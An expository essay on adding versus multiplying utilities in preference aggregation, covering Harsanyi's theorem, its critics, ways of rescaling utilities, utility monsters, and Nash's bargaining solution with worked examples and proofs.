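# Geometric and arithmetic aggregation of preferences, and where to draw the boundary between them

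## Adding and multiplying utilities

Preference aggregation is the problem of turning the preferences of several parties into one choice. A party can be a person, a group, or one of several desires within a single person. For example, a married couple has to pick one city to live in, a board has to adopt one budget, and a person who wants both rest and money has to decide how to spend Saturday. Economists and philosophers usually represent each party's preferences by numbers, called utilities, and then look for a rule to combine them.

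Two standard rules for combining utilities are to add them and to multiply them. Adding picks the option with the largest total, even if some party gets nothing from it. Classical utilitarianism uses this rule, and the best-known formal argument for it is a theorem by John Harsanyi. Multiplying gives a score of zero to any option that leaves some party at zero, so it never picks such an option when another gives every party something. In *The Bargaining Problem*, John Nash (1950) derived the product rule from a short list of axioms about how two rational bargainers would settle. In *Geometric Rationality*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Scott Garrabrant (2022) argued for multiplying as a general habit of thought and proposed a way to use both rules at once.

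### What a utility function represents

Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick took utility to be an amount of pleasure or happiness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, contemporary decision theorists usually mean only that an outcome has a higher utility for a party if the party prefers it. The preference need not be selfish. For someone who would rather give money to charity than spend it on lavish dinners, the donation has a higher utility.

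A ranking of outcomes alone carries too little information to choose between acts, though, as the encyclopedia's umbrella example shows. There is a 60 percent chance of rain. The best outcome is to walk dry with free hands, the middle one is to walk dry while carrying an umbrella, and the worst is to get wet. Suppose the utilities are 10, 5 and 0. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order of the outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4.

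The two sets of numbers describe walkers with different attitudes to gambles. The first walker values carrying the umbrella for certain as much as a gamble with a 50 percent chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. The second values it as much as the same kind of gamble with a one-in-three chance of the best outcome. Leaving the umbrella at home amounts to a 40 percent chance of the best outcome, so the first walker prefers to carry the umbrella and the second prefers to leave it.

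A utility function has to represent preferences over lotteries, in which each outcome has some probability. In Nash's example, Mr. Smith knows that a coin toss tomorrow will decide whether he gets a Buick or a Cadillac. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that if a party's preferences over lotteries meet a few consistency conditions, there is a utility function such that the party always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Their proof also provides a way to measure utility. The worst outcome is assigned 0 and the best 1. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability at which the party is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with that probability and the worst otherwise.

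The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. As Nash puts it, if u is a utility function for someone's preferences, then so is au + b for any positive a. Tripling the first walker's numbers and adding 7 gives the outcomes utilities of 37, 22 and 7. Taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 22 and leaving it 19, so the advice is still to take it. Temperature scales differ in the same way, since Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different sizes of degree. Changing b moves the zero point, which is the outcome to which the party's utility function assigns zero, and the scaling factor a sets the size of the unit.

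This freedom is harmless when one party decides alone. It becomes a problem with two parties, because Alice's preferences fix only her own utilities, Bob's fix only his, and nobody's preferences connect the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens assuming that Alice's 10 equals Bob's 10 to assuming that an A in differential equations equals an A in basket weaving.

How serious this is depends on what the numbers measure. In his textbook chapter *Cardinal Welfarism*, the economist Hervé Moulin points out that the distance from a person's home to a public facility is objective, and that the amount of a vitamin someone needs to be healthy is largely objective too. But there is no common scale for comparing how much different people like a piece of cake.

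### The two means

Suppose an option gives n parties the expected utilities u₁, u₂, …, uₙ. Each party also has a weight, its share of influence in the combination, and the weights w₁, w₂, …, wₙ are positive and sum to one. The weighted arithmetic mean is

A = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

and the weighted geometric mean is

G = u₁^w₁ × u₂^w₂ × … × uₙ^wₙ

where the weights have become exponents. With two parties of equal weight, A is half the sum and G is the square root of the product. The arithmetic rule chooses the option with the highest A, and the geometric rule chooses the option with the highest G. The geometric rule needs utilities that are not negative, so it compares only options that leave every party at or above its zero point.

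When an option involves chance, each party's expected utility is calculated first, and the expected utilities are then combined. For example, a coin toss might decide between an outcome worth 1 to Alice and 0 to Bob and an outcome worth 0 to Alice and 1 to Bob. Each party's expected utility is 0.5, so G is 0.5, even though one of them will get 0. Calculating G for each outcome and then averaging would give 0. The order makes no difference for the arithmetic rule.

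The geometric rule has a second form, which is the one most economists and statisticians meet first. Logarithms turn products into sums and exponents into multipliers, so

log G = w₁ log u₁ + w₂ log u₂ + … + wₙ log uₙ

Because the logarithm is an increasing function, maximizing the weighted geometric mean G of utilities picks the same option as maximizing the weighted sum of their logarithms. If a party's utility is zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, which again puts the option last. Raising a utility from 1 to 2 adds as much to its logarithm as raising it from 10 to 20, so with equal weights, doubling one party's utility counts the same as doubling any other's. Under the arithmetic rule, the gain from 10 to 20 would count ten times as much as the gain from 1 to 2.

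G is never larger than A, and the two are equal only when all the parties have the same utility. For two parties of equal weight with utilities x and y, expanding (√x − √y)² ≥ 0 gives x + y ≥ 2√(xy), so half the sum is at least the square root of the product. Utilities of (5, 5) and (9, 1) both have an arithmetic mean of 5, but their geometric means are 5 and 3. If the units are comparable, the gap between the means acts as a penalty for inequality.

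### What happens when the units change

Two parties of equal weight have three options. The first party's favourite gives them utilities of (1, 0), the second party's favourite gives (0, 1), and a compromise gives (0.7, 0.7). The compromise scores highest whether the utilities are added or multiplied. Multiplying all of the first party's utilities by ten doesn't change what that party prefers, even among lotteries.

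| Option | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean, first party × 10 | Geometric mean, first party × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First party's favourite | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Second party's favourite | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Compromise | 0.7 | 0.7 | 3.85 | 2.21 |

The arithmetic rule switches to the first party's favourite, which now scores 5 against 3.85. Any factor above 7/3 would have the same effect. The geometric rule still chooses the same option, because the change multiplies every option's score by the square root of ten, which preserves their order.

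The geometric rule, in turn, is sensitive to where each party's zero point is set. Adding 2 to each of the first party's original utilities also leaves that party's preferences unchanged, and the options become (3, 0), (2, 1) and (2.7, 0.7). Their arithmetic means are 1.5, 1.5 and 1.7, so the arithmetic rule still picks the compromise. Their geometric means are 0, 1.41 and 1.37, so the geometric rule now picks the second party's favourite. With the new numbers, the first party appears well off under every option, so the geometric rule gives more weight to the second party.

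Each rule thus depends on only one of the two arbitrary inputs. Moulin reports that, among rules that treat the parties symmetrically, only the sum is unaffected by changes to individual zero points, and only the product is unaffected by changes to individual scaling factors. That is a fair reason to give these two means more attention than the harmonic mean or any other.

A party that knows the rule can try to exploit this. Moulin imagines people who share a room with one radio, each of whom likes a single station, and a manager who divides up the airtime. Suppose seven of them like jazz and report a utility of 1 for hearing it, and three like news and report 3. Adding gives news all the airtime, because 9 is more than 7. Multiplying gives jazz 70 percent and news 30 percent, in proportion to the number of fans, whatever intensities they report. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian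 Bargaining Solution* argues that players can manipulate the plain sum by rescaling the utilities they declare, and that, strictly speaking, the sum is not well defined for von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. One fix is to rescale every party's utilities to run from 0 to 1 before adding them. In the three-option example, this undoes the tenfold change and restores the compromise.

Ignoring intensity can be a drawback. If the three news listeners really care three times as much, and somebody can establish that they do, the geometric rule discards a fact that many people would want to count. The argument for the rule is strongest where the reported numbers are matters of taste and nobody can check them.

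### Garrabrant's case for thinking in products

*The Geometric Expectation* (2022), a post in Garrabrant's series, collects several examples of such logarithms, including some outside bargaining. Kelly betting, a method for deciding how much of one's money to stake on a gamble, maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. The logarithmic scoring rule rewards forecasters for honest probabilities by scoring them on the logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer. Nash's solution maximizes an expected logarithm of utility if each party's weight is read as the probability that someone who did not yet know which party they were would turn out to be that one.

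He argues that the logarithm is an artefact of notation. Mathematicians have a standard name and symbol for the average that adds, but no equally familiar ones for the average that multiplies, which he calls the geometric expectation. Maximizing it is equivalent to maximizing an expected logarithm, so people who lack the concept use the logarithm instead. He also objects to the logarithm's units. The geometric expectation of a sum of money is in dollars, while the expected logarithm is in "log dollars", a unit he says he doesn't understand.

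Maximizing the arithmetic mean can lead to very different choices from maximizing the geometric mean, as Kelly betting shows. Suppose a gambler can bet at even odds on an event with a 60 percent chance. The arithmetic mean of final wealth rises with every extra dollar staked, so maximizing it means betting everything and going broke two times in five. The geometric mean is highest when the gambler stakes a fifth of their wealth. These means combine one person's wealth across possible futures, but the same formulas can combine the utilities of several parties, with weights in place of probabilities.

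Garrabrant also hypothesizes that evolution inclined humans towards geometric averaging and that the intellectual culture around LessWrong has drawn its members too far from it. The post offers no evidence for this, and the mathematics does not depend on it.

Commenters on the post focused on the choice of zero point, which is the geometric rule's weakness. One considered an even chance of one cent or $100. The geometric mean of the two prizes is $1, an absurdly low value for the gamble. If the prizes are instead added to existing wealth of $1,000, the geometric mean is about $1,048.81, so the gamble is worth nearly $49. Money has a natural zero, an empty account, but utilities do not, so the geometric rule gives no answer for them until someone chooses one.

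### The boundary between the two rules

In *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* (24 November 2022), Garrabrant calls the line between where one adds utilities and where one multiplies them the AM-GM boundary, after the arithmetic and geometric means. Sub-agents inside the boundary form a cluster, which counts as a single party whose utility is the sum of theirs. The utilities of different clusters are multiplied. Within a cluster, sub-agents may exploit one another, by which he means that the total is increased regardless of whether every member gets a share. For example, if Ann and Ben share a household and Cora lives next door, three options might give Ann, Ben and Cora utilities of (2, 2, 2), (6, 0, 2) and (9, 0, 0), in comparable units. If each person is a separate party, the products are 8, 0 and 0, so the even split wins. If the household is one cluster, its totals are 4,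 6 and 9, and multiplying by Cora's utility gives 8, 12 and 0. The second option then wins, which leaves Ben with nothing but protects Cora. If all three people form one cluster, the totals are 6, 8 and 9, so the third option wins and only Ann gets anything.

The preferences and the numbers stayed fixed, but each way of drawing the boundary produced a different winner. Anyone combining preferences therefore has to settle more than whether to add or multiply. Multiplying requires a zero point for every party, adding requires a common unit, if only among the members of a cluster, and both require weights. Another question to settle is whether the group may choose by lottery, as the radio listeners in effect did when they split the airtime, and whether it can do so without giving up the independence axiom. That axiom, part of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, says that mixing the same third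 lottery into two options never reverses the preference between them. Someone also has to decide who counts as one party, which in the example determined whether Ben got anything.

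## When to add utilities

Adding utilities can leave Ben with nothing, so it needs a justification, and for most of its history it had none. Bentham told his readers to add up the good and bad tendencies of an act over everyone it affects. Greaves observes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that neither Bentham nor Mill gave a reason for adding the numbers rather than combining them in some other way. The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955).

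### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi assumed that each party's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and that the group's preferences do too. He also assumed that if every party is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is indifferent between them. From this it follows that the group's utility U is a weighted sum of the parties' utilities:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c

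The constant c does not affect choices. Some weights could still be zero or negative. To make them all positive, the group must also prefer any lottery that is better for at least one party and worse for none.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof for two people that needs little more than coin tosses. Suppose Ann and Ben will each receive a gift. Each assigns utility 0 to the worst gift and 1 to the best. Let U(a, b) be the group's utility when Ann's gift is worth a to her and Ben's is worth b to him, with U(0, 0) = 0 and U(1, 1) = 1.

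Now compare two coin tosses. In the joint toss, heads gives Ann a gift worth a and Ben a gift worth b, while tails gives both of them the worst gift. In the split toss, heads gives Ann her gift and Ben the worst one, while tails gives Ben his gift and Ann the worst one. Ann has a 50 percent chance of her gift in both cases, and Ben has a 50 percent chance of his. Both are indifferent, so the group must be indifferent as well:

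½U(a, b) + ½U(0, 0) = ½U(a, 0) + ½U(0, b)

Since U(0, 0) is 0, U(a, b) = U(a, 0) + U(0, b). By the definition of her utility, Ann is indifferent between a gift worth a and a gamble that yields the best gift with probability a and the worst otherwise. If Ben gets the worst gift either way, he is indifferent too, so U(a, 0) = a × U(1, 0). Likewise, U(0, b) = b × U(0, 1). The group's utility is therefore wa + vb, where w is the value the group places on Ann getting her best gift and Ben his worst, and v is the value it places on the reverse.

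The proof assumes that any gift to Ann can be combined with any gift to Ben. Harsanyi relied on this assumption without stating it. Others later proved the theorem without it, but the weights are then not always unique.

The coin tosses also show a drawback of Harsanyi's assumptions. In the joint toss, Ann and Ben either both gain or both miss out. In the split toss, exactly one of them gains. Someone who cares about equality might well prefer the joint toss, but the assumptions don't allow the group to prefer it. Some philosophers therefore accept that the group should follow its members' unanimous preferences between certain outcomes, but reject this principle for gambles. Others, following Peter Diamond, deny that a group must satisfy the independence axiom. The geometric rule violates that axiom, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The rule depends only on each party's expected utility,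 so it ranks the two tosses equally.

Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post *Harsanyi's trick* objects more generally that the assumptions look harmless individually but together imply that a gamble between two outcomes is exactly as good as an outcome halfway between them. This rules out diminishing returns, and it means the value of Ann's share can't depend on the size of Ben's. Schwarz applies the same reasoning to holidays judged by distance and duration, and gets the absurd result that a holiday's value is its distance plus its duration, whether one measures distance in kilometres or in the logarithm of kilometres.

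The analogy is less damaging than it looks. There is no reason to think a gamble between a near and a far destination is as good as a trip of medium length, but Ann's utilities were defined by gambles. A gift worth 0.5 to her is, by definition, one she would exchange for an even chance of the best or the worst, so averaging is legitimate for her taken alone. Schwarz does show how much depends on the group caring only about each party's expected utility.

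### Not knowing who one will be

Harsanyi had published a different argument two years earlier. In it, an observer has an equal chance of becoming any of n people, and would take on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. Harsanyi held that the morally better outcome is the one this observer would prefer. If the observer is rational in the sense of expected utility theory, the value of an outcome is the arithmetic mean of the utilities of being each person in it, with a weight of 1/n on each.

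John Rawls used a similar thought experiment and concluded that people behind the "veil of ignorance" would choose the outcome that is best for the worst-off. Greaves notes that this requires a highly non-standard decision theory. Garrabrant also starts behind the veil but takes the geometric mean over the people one might turn out to be.

The equal chances of being Ann or Ben only partly determine the weights, which also depend on how the observer scales each person's utilities. Harsanyi requires the observer to agree with Ann about Ann's options and with Ben about Ben's, but he doesn't specify how being Ann with her best gift compares with being Ben with his. An observer who thinks Ann would enjoy her best gift far more than Ben would enjoy his will give Ann's utilities a larger scaling factor, and another observer may disagree.

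In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) thought that people compare one person's utility with another's all the time. For example, someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert wonders which friend would enjoy it most. This requires comparing how much each friend would gain, but not how happy each friend is to begin with. The arithmetic rule also requires comparing only gains and losses, whereas a rule that helps the worst-off requires comparing people's levels of utility.

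Harsanyi held that people's tastes differ because of their genes, upbringing and experience, and that psychological laws connect these to the satisfaction people get from a given situation. We know those laws poorly, so our comparisons of people's satisfaction will often be mistaken, particularly across cultures, but they are still meaningful. He admitted that some cases might be hopeless, such as deciding whether admirers of very esoteric abstract art enjoy it as much as they claim.

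### The objection from Sen and Weymark

The economist Amartya Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it had much to do with utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to maximize the sum of well-being, but Harsanyi summed von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which represent preferences over lotteries. Nothing in the theorem shows that these utilities measure well-being.

Suppose, for instance, that each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, as it might be if they are risk-averse. One outcome gives two people 5 units of well-being each, and another gives them 10 and 0. Total well-being is the same, but the utilities add up to about 4.47 in the equal outcome and 3.16 in the unequal one, so a group that maximizes the sum of utilities prefers the equal outcome. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that this is prioritarianism, the view that benefits to the worse-off matter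 more. Harsanyi's theorem is compatible with this view. The theorem links attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality, so a group whose members are risk-averse about well-being must also be averse to inequality in well-being.

John Weymark added that the sum is partly a matter of notation. Suppose we replace each person's utility u with v = eᵘ. Ranking riskless outcomes by u₁ + u₂ gives the same order as ranking them by v₁ × v₂, so we could also describe the group as multiplying. This would not be the geometric rule, because the expected value of v does not represent a person's preferences over lotteries. But Weymark considers the choice of u over v arbitrary as far as well-being is concerned.

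One of several replies is that well-being and utility coincide because one should be risk-neutral about well-being. This implies that an even chance of doubling one's well-being or losing all of it is exactly as good as keeping what one has, which few people find plausible at first sight.

Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise quantitative meaning before decision theory. She compares it to the size of cubic boxes. Everyone agrees which of two boxes is bigger, but "twice as big" has no definite meaning until someone chooses whether to measure side length, face area or volume. Harsanyi chose a measure for well-being, and on that measure the utilitarian claim is true. If Greaves is right, Sen's question about whether utility "really" measures well-being has no determinate answer.

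Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, start with a Benthamite utilitarian, who already has a measure of each person's well-being and ranks riskless outcomes by the total. They then suppose that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. By his theorem, the extended ranking follows a weighted sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, so this sum and the sum of well-being rank riskless outcomes in the same order. When people's interests vary enough, the two sums can agree only if each person's well-being is a linear function of their utility, which is the connection Sen found missing. This answers Sen for anyone who is already a utilitarian. A prioritarian can reject the starting point, and Fleurbaey and Mongin say they are not trying to prove utilitarianism.

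The dispute matters less to someone who has to combine preferences than to a moral philosopher. If the aim is to respect what the parties would choose, von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities are the right input, whether or not they also measure well-being. The theorem also leaves the weights open, which is a more serious problem. In the proof above, w was the value that the group placed on Ann getting her best gift and Ben his worst, so the group had to know how to trade Ann off against Ben before it could use the theorem. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi's theorems establish at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

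### Two ways to fix the scales

One way to close the gap is to require impartiality, meaning that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This puts everyone's utilities on the same scale, but applying it requires knowing when Ann is exactly as well off as Ben. When nobody can tell, a common alternative is to rescale each party's utilities by a statistical formula and then add them with equal weights. One formula is the earlier fix of giving every party the range from 0 to 1. Another gives every party the same variance, a measure of how widely utilities are spread around their average.

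Suppose Ann and Ben are choosing among four holidays. Ann loves the mountains and hardly cares about the other options. Ben would be equally happy at a lake or in a city. Their utilities already run from 0 to 1. To equalize the variances, we divide each person's utilities by their standard deviation (the square root of the variance), which is 0.42 for Ann and 0.5 for Ben if all four options count equally.

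| Holiday | Ann | Ben | Sum with equal ranges | Sum with equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountains | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.38 |
| Lake | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.24 |
| City | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They go to the lake if their utilities are scaled to have equal ranges, but to the mountains if the variances are equalized instead. Ann is nearly indifferent between three of the four options, so her variance is small, and equalizing the variances magnifies her one strong preference.

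Both methods also depend on options that nobody would choose. If the city is removed, the sums with equal variances become 2.22 for the mountains and 2.34 for the lake, so Ann and Ben now go to the lake. With equal ranges, suppose the travel agent adds a cruise, which Ann values at 0 and Ben at −1. Rescaling Ben's utilities to include the cruise halves the differences between his utilities for the other options. The mountains now score 1.5 and the lake 1.1, although neither person's feelings about mountains or lakes have changed.

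Equal ranges reward some exaggeration too. Ann could claim that the lake is worth 0 to her, which would bring it down to a tie with the mountains. The best-known argument for equal variances comes from William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, reports that they showed that under strong assumptions of ignorance, equal variances give all parties equal voting power, meaning each is equally likely to change which option wins. This kind of fairness is attractive for a voting procedure designed before anyone knows the options, but it is a weaker reason to send Ben to the mountains once the four holidays are known.

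### Who sets the weights

An option is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative is a Pareto improvement on it. If the parties can use lotteries, then every Pareto-optimal option maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. Suppose each option is plotted as a point, with one party's expected utility on each axis. A lottery between two options lies on the straight line between their points, so the set of available points is convex (it has no dents). Through any Pareto-optimal point, there is therefore a straight line that touches the set without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the weights for which the point has the highest weighted sum.

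Among the earlier options of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7), the compromise has the highest weighted sum as long as each party's weight is between 30 and 70 percent. The geometric rule also chose the compromise, so someone who saw only the result could not tell whether the parties had added or multiplied their utilities. Any sensible choice can be described afterwards as maximizing some weighted sum. People disagree about who sets the weights, and whether they do so before or after seeing the options.

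Treutlein illustrates this disagreement with agents in distant parts of the universe who cannot communicate. Each has reason to think that similar agents elsewhere will reason the same way, so each could gain if all of them pursued a compromise between their values. He proves that they must all use the same weights to reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, at least when their trade-offs are smooth. Suppose Ann can give up 1 unit of her own utility to raise Ben's by 2, while Ben can raise Ann's by only 1 for each unit he gives up. If Ann gives up 1 unit and Ben gives up 1.5, each ends up half a unit better off, so their starting point was not Pareto optimal.

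Treutlein argues against finding these common weights by equalizing variances, using the following example. If two parties each do what is best for themselves, they get (0, 0). The other possible outcomes are (−3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−4, 2). Both parties' utilities have the same variance, so equalizing the variances leaves them on the same scale, and the highest sum is at (−1, 3). The first party would have been better off with no deal, so a rational party would refuse to take part. Treutlein concludes that the parties should pick the compromise directly, using a bargaining solution such as Nash's, and then work out which weights it corresponds to.

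This argument is strong when the parties are free to walk away, but much weaker when they aren't. A parent could reasonably ask one child to give up 1 unit so that another gains 3, provided the units are comparable, and the first child's wish to be left out would not be decisive.

### Utility monsters

In 1974, Robert Nozick objected to adding utilities with the example of a utility monster, a being who would gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people would lose. Maximizing the sum would seem to require everyone else to sacrifice themselves to it. Chappell recounts this objection in *Negative Utility Monsters* and replies by imagining a monster that begins in a state of massive suffering. Giving this monster priority seems much less outrageous, which suggests that Nozick's version gets some of its force from our picturing a creature that is already very well off.

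Garrabrant uses two *Sesame Street* characters to show that maximizing the minimum utility, like maximizing the sum, can direct nearly all of a group's resources to one member. Cookie Monster gets a "bazillion" units of utility from every cookie, so a group that maximizes the sum should spend nearly everything it has on cookies for him. Oscar the Grouch hates everything, and his utility never rises above a bazillionth of a unit. If a group maximizes the minimum and can easily lift everyone else above that level, it should devote nearly all its resources to Oscar.

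When the utilities represent only preferences, neither Cookie Monster nor Oscar has to be unusual in what he wants. Dividing all of Cookie Monster's utilities or multiplying all of Oscar's by a huge number leaves their preferences unchanged. The monsters then illustrate the danger of careless scaling. Giving their utilities equal ranges would put both characters on a scale from 0 to 1. Garrabrant also found that some choice of scaling factors makes the sum and the minimum recommend the same option. The philosopher Nebel pointed out in a forum comment that Harsanyi's assumptions produce a monster only with a further assumption, such as that utilities have no upper limit.

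Nozick's objection still applies when units of utility can be meaningfully compared between people. If somebody could establish that one person gains a thousand times as much from each cookie as others do, rescaling would not remove the problem, and anyone who adds utilities would have to give that person the cookies.

### Parties with different beliefs

So far, everyone has agreed on the probabilities. Harsanyi's theorem needs this, because the proof assumes that Ann, Ben and the group all assign the same probabilities to the coin. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, mentions versions of the theorem for subjective uncertainty, where the probabilities are the parties' own judgements. In 1995 he proved that when these judgements differ, no group preference can both satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice and respect every unanimous preference of the group's members, except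 in special cases such as letting one party dictate.

Suppose Ann and Ben are deciding which of them will get a prize tomorrow, worth 1 to whoever gets it. Ann thinks there is a 90 percent chance of rain, and Ben thinks there is a 10 percent chance. If they agree to toss a coin for the prize, each has an expected utility of 0.5. If they agree that Ann gets it if it rains and Ben gets it if it doesn't, each expects a utility of 0.9 according to their own beliefs, so both prefer this to the coin. But suppose the group maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, using fixed weights and a single belief about the weather. If the weights are equal, the sum is the same whoever wins, so the group has no reason to prefer the bet on the weather to the coin. If the weights are unequal, the group should give the prize to the person with more weight, whatever the weather.

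To get the plan that both of them want, the group has to calculate each party's expected utility with that party's own beliefs. Andrew Critch showed in 2017 what this implies for decisions made over time. Before the weather is known, the group maximizes

w₁ × (Ann's expected utility by her beliefs) + w₂ × (Ben's expected utility by his beliefs)

Each party's expected utility is a sum over possible observations, and each term contains the probability that the party gave to that observation. After an observation, the best action therefore maximizes a weighted sum of expected utilities, with each party's original weight multiplied by the probability it gave to that observation. If Ann and Ben start with equal weights and it rains, the new weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1, so Ann has 90 percent of the influence. If the plan covers later decisions too, she keeps that influence until further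 observations change the weights. Weight shifts toward whoever predicts better, and both parties agree to this in advance because each expects to be the better predictor.

A group may have reason not to honour such an agreement. Ann and Ben both like the weather plan, but for opposite reasons, and they can't both be well calibrated. Greaves reports an argument by Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people's tastes deserve deference but their factual beliefs don't. On that view, Ann and Ben should first settle on the best available forecast and then add their utilities with fixed weights. This seems right for a public body with better evidence than its members have. It is harder to impose on two independent parties who each trust their own forecast and could make the bet privately anyway.

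### Where adding is the right rule

A town choosing a site for a fire station is close to an ideal case for adding utilities. Response times are measured in minutes, and a minute's delay does about as much damage in one street as in another, so there is a common unit that anyone can check. All residents can rely on the same records of traffic and past fires. No neighbourhood can leave the town over the choice of site, and the weights can be fixed at one per household before anyone sees the proposed sites. Two business partners who are splitting up lack these conditions. Each can exaggerate how much the company name means to them, they have different forecasts of what it will earn, and either can walk out and go to court.

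Even the town should add only if it accepts that nothing but the total matters. The site with the lowest total response time might leave a remote farm waiting 25 minutes for a fire engine. If the residents think the farm is owed some protection however few people live there, they have a reason not to add, even with better measurements.

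## When to multiply utilities

Nash wrote his 1950 paper about bargains like the one between the two business partners. He assumed two highly rational people of equal bargaining skill who know each other's preferences, and worked out how much each should expect to gain.

His example is a barter between Bill and Jack, who have no money.

| Item | Owner | Worth to Bill | Worth to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
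| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

Bill and Jack each value a bundle at the sum of the values of its items, and each assigns zero utility to keeping what he already owns. In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack the book, whip, ball and bat and receives the pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 20 − 8 = 12 and Jack gains 9 − 4 = 5. The product of their gains is 60, and no other exchange gives a higher product, even if they can use a lottery to choose between exchanges.

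Adding utilities gives a less definite answer, because several exchanges reach the highest possible total gain of 18. In one of them, Bill gets the pen, toy and knife for the book alone, so he gains 18 and Jack gains nothing. The answer also depends on the units. If all of Jack's utilities were ten times as large, maximizing the sum would require Bill to give Jack everything he owns and get at most the pen in return.

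### The axioms and the proof

Suppose Ann and Ben are bargaining, and each assigns zero utility to reaching no agreement. The pairs of expected utilities available to them form a convex set, because they can use lotteries. Nash looked for a rule that picks one pair from every such set and meets four requirements. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, spells out the requirement about units, which Nash had left partly implicit.

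- Pareto optimality: the rule never picks a point if another available point is better for both parties.
- Symmetry: if swapping the parties leaves the set of available points unchanged, both parties get the same utility.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one party's utilities by a positive number doesn't change which agreement the rule picks.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the rule picks a point from a large set, it picks the same point from any smaller set that still contains it.

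The last requirement is about removing options. It is unrelated to the similarly named independence axiom of expected utility theory, which is about mixing lotteries.

Only one rule satisfies all four axioms, and it picks the point (a, b) with the highest product of utilities. This point is unique, because if two different points tied, an even lottery between them would have a higher product than either. The proof then takes four steps.

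1. Divide all of Ann's utilities by a and all of Ben's by b, so that the point becomes (1, 1). By scale invariance, this doesn't affect which agreement the rule picks.
2. No available point now has utilities that add up to more than 2. Suppose some point (x, y) did. A lottery that yields (x, y) with a small probability t and (1, 1) otherwise would have the product (1 + t(x − 1))(1 + t(y − 1)) = 1 + t(x + y − 2) + t²(x − 1)(y − 1). When t is small enough, the last term is negligible and the product is greater than 1. But (1, 1) has the highest product, so there is no such point.
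3. All the available points therefore lie on or below the line on which the two utilities add up to 2. Draw a large square that contains all of them, has one side on this line, and looks the same when the parties are swapped. If every point in the square were available, symmetry would require equal utilities, and Pareto optimality would rule out every equal pair except (1, 1).
4. Now remove the points that were added to complete the square. The point (1, 1) is still available, so by the independence of irrelevant alternatives the rule still picks it.

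For Bill and Jack, step 1 divides Bill's gains by 12 and Jack's by 5. The lopsided exchange worth (18, 0) becomes (1.5, 0), and an exchange worth (14, 4) becomes about (1.17, 0.8). The numbers in each new pair add up to less than 2.

Roth proved that Pareto optimality can be replaced here with the requirement that both parties gain something. Suppose Ann and Ben can divide 10 units in any way, or waste some, and a rule gives them only (3, 3). If all utilities are multiplied by 0.6, the available points are those that add up to 6 or less. All of these were available before, and (3, 3) is still among them, so by the independence of irrelevant alternatives the rule must still pick it. But by scale invariance it must pick (1.8, 1.8). The same contradiction arises for any wasteful rule, except one that always leaves both parties at zero. Anyone who rejects the product therefore has to give up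 symmetry, scale invariance or the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

### A game that leads to the product

The axioms describe what a reasonable agreement looks like, but they don't explain why two selfish negotiators would reach it. Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, discuss a simple game by Rubinstein, Safra and Thomson that does explain this. Ann proposes a division. Ben replies with a counter-offer and a number p between 0 and 1. With probability 1 − p, talks collapse and both get zero. Otherwise Ann chooses between Ben's counter-offer and her own proposal scaled down by p.

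Suppose there are 10 units to divide and Ann asks for 8. She will accept a counter-offer that gives her x if x is at least 8p, so the highest p Ben can name is x/8. His expected utility is then (x/8) × (10 − x), which he maximizes by maximizing the product of the two shares, x(10 − x). He therefore offers 5 each and names a p of 5/8. This gives each of them an expected utility of 3.125. Ben does better than the 2 Ann had offered him, and Ann would have done better to propose 5 each from the start.

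Other games can have different outcomes. In a game that Nash published in 1953, both parties name their demands at the same time, and each gets what they asked for if the demands are compatible and nothing otherwise. Every Pareto-optimal division is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither party could gain by changing their demand alone. So the game with counter-offers shows only that self-interest can lead to the product.

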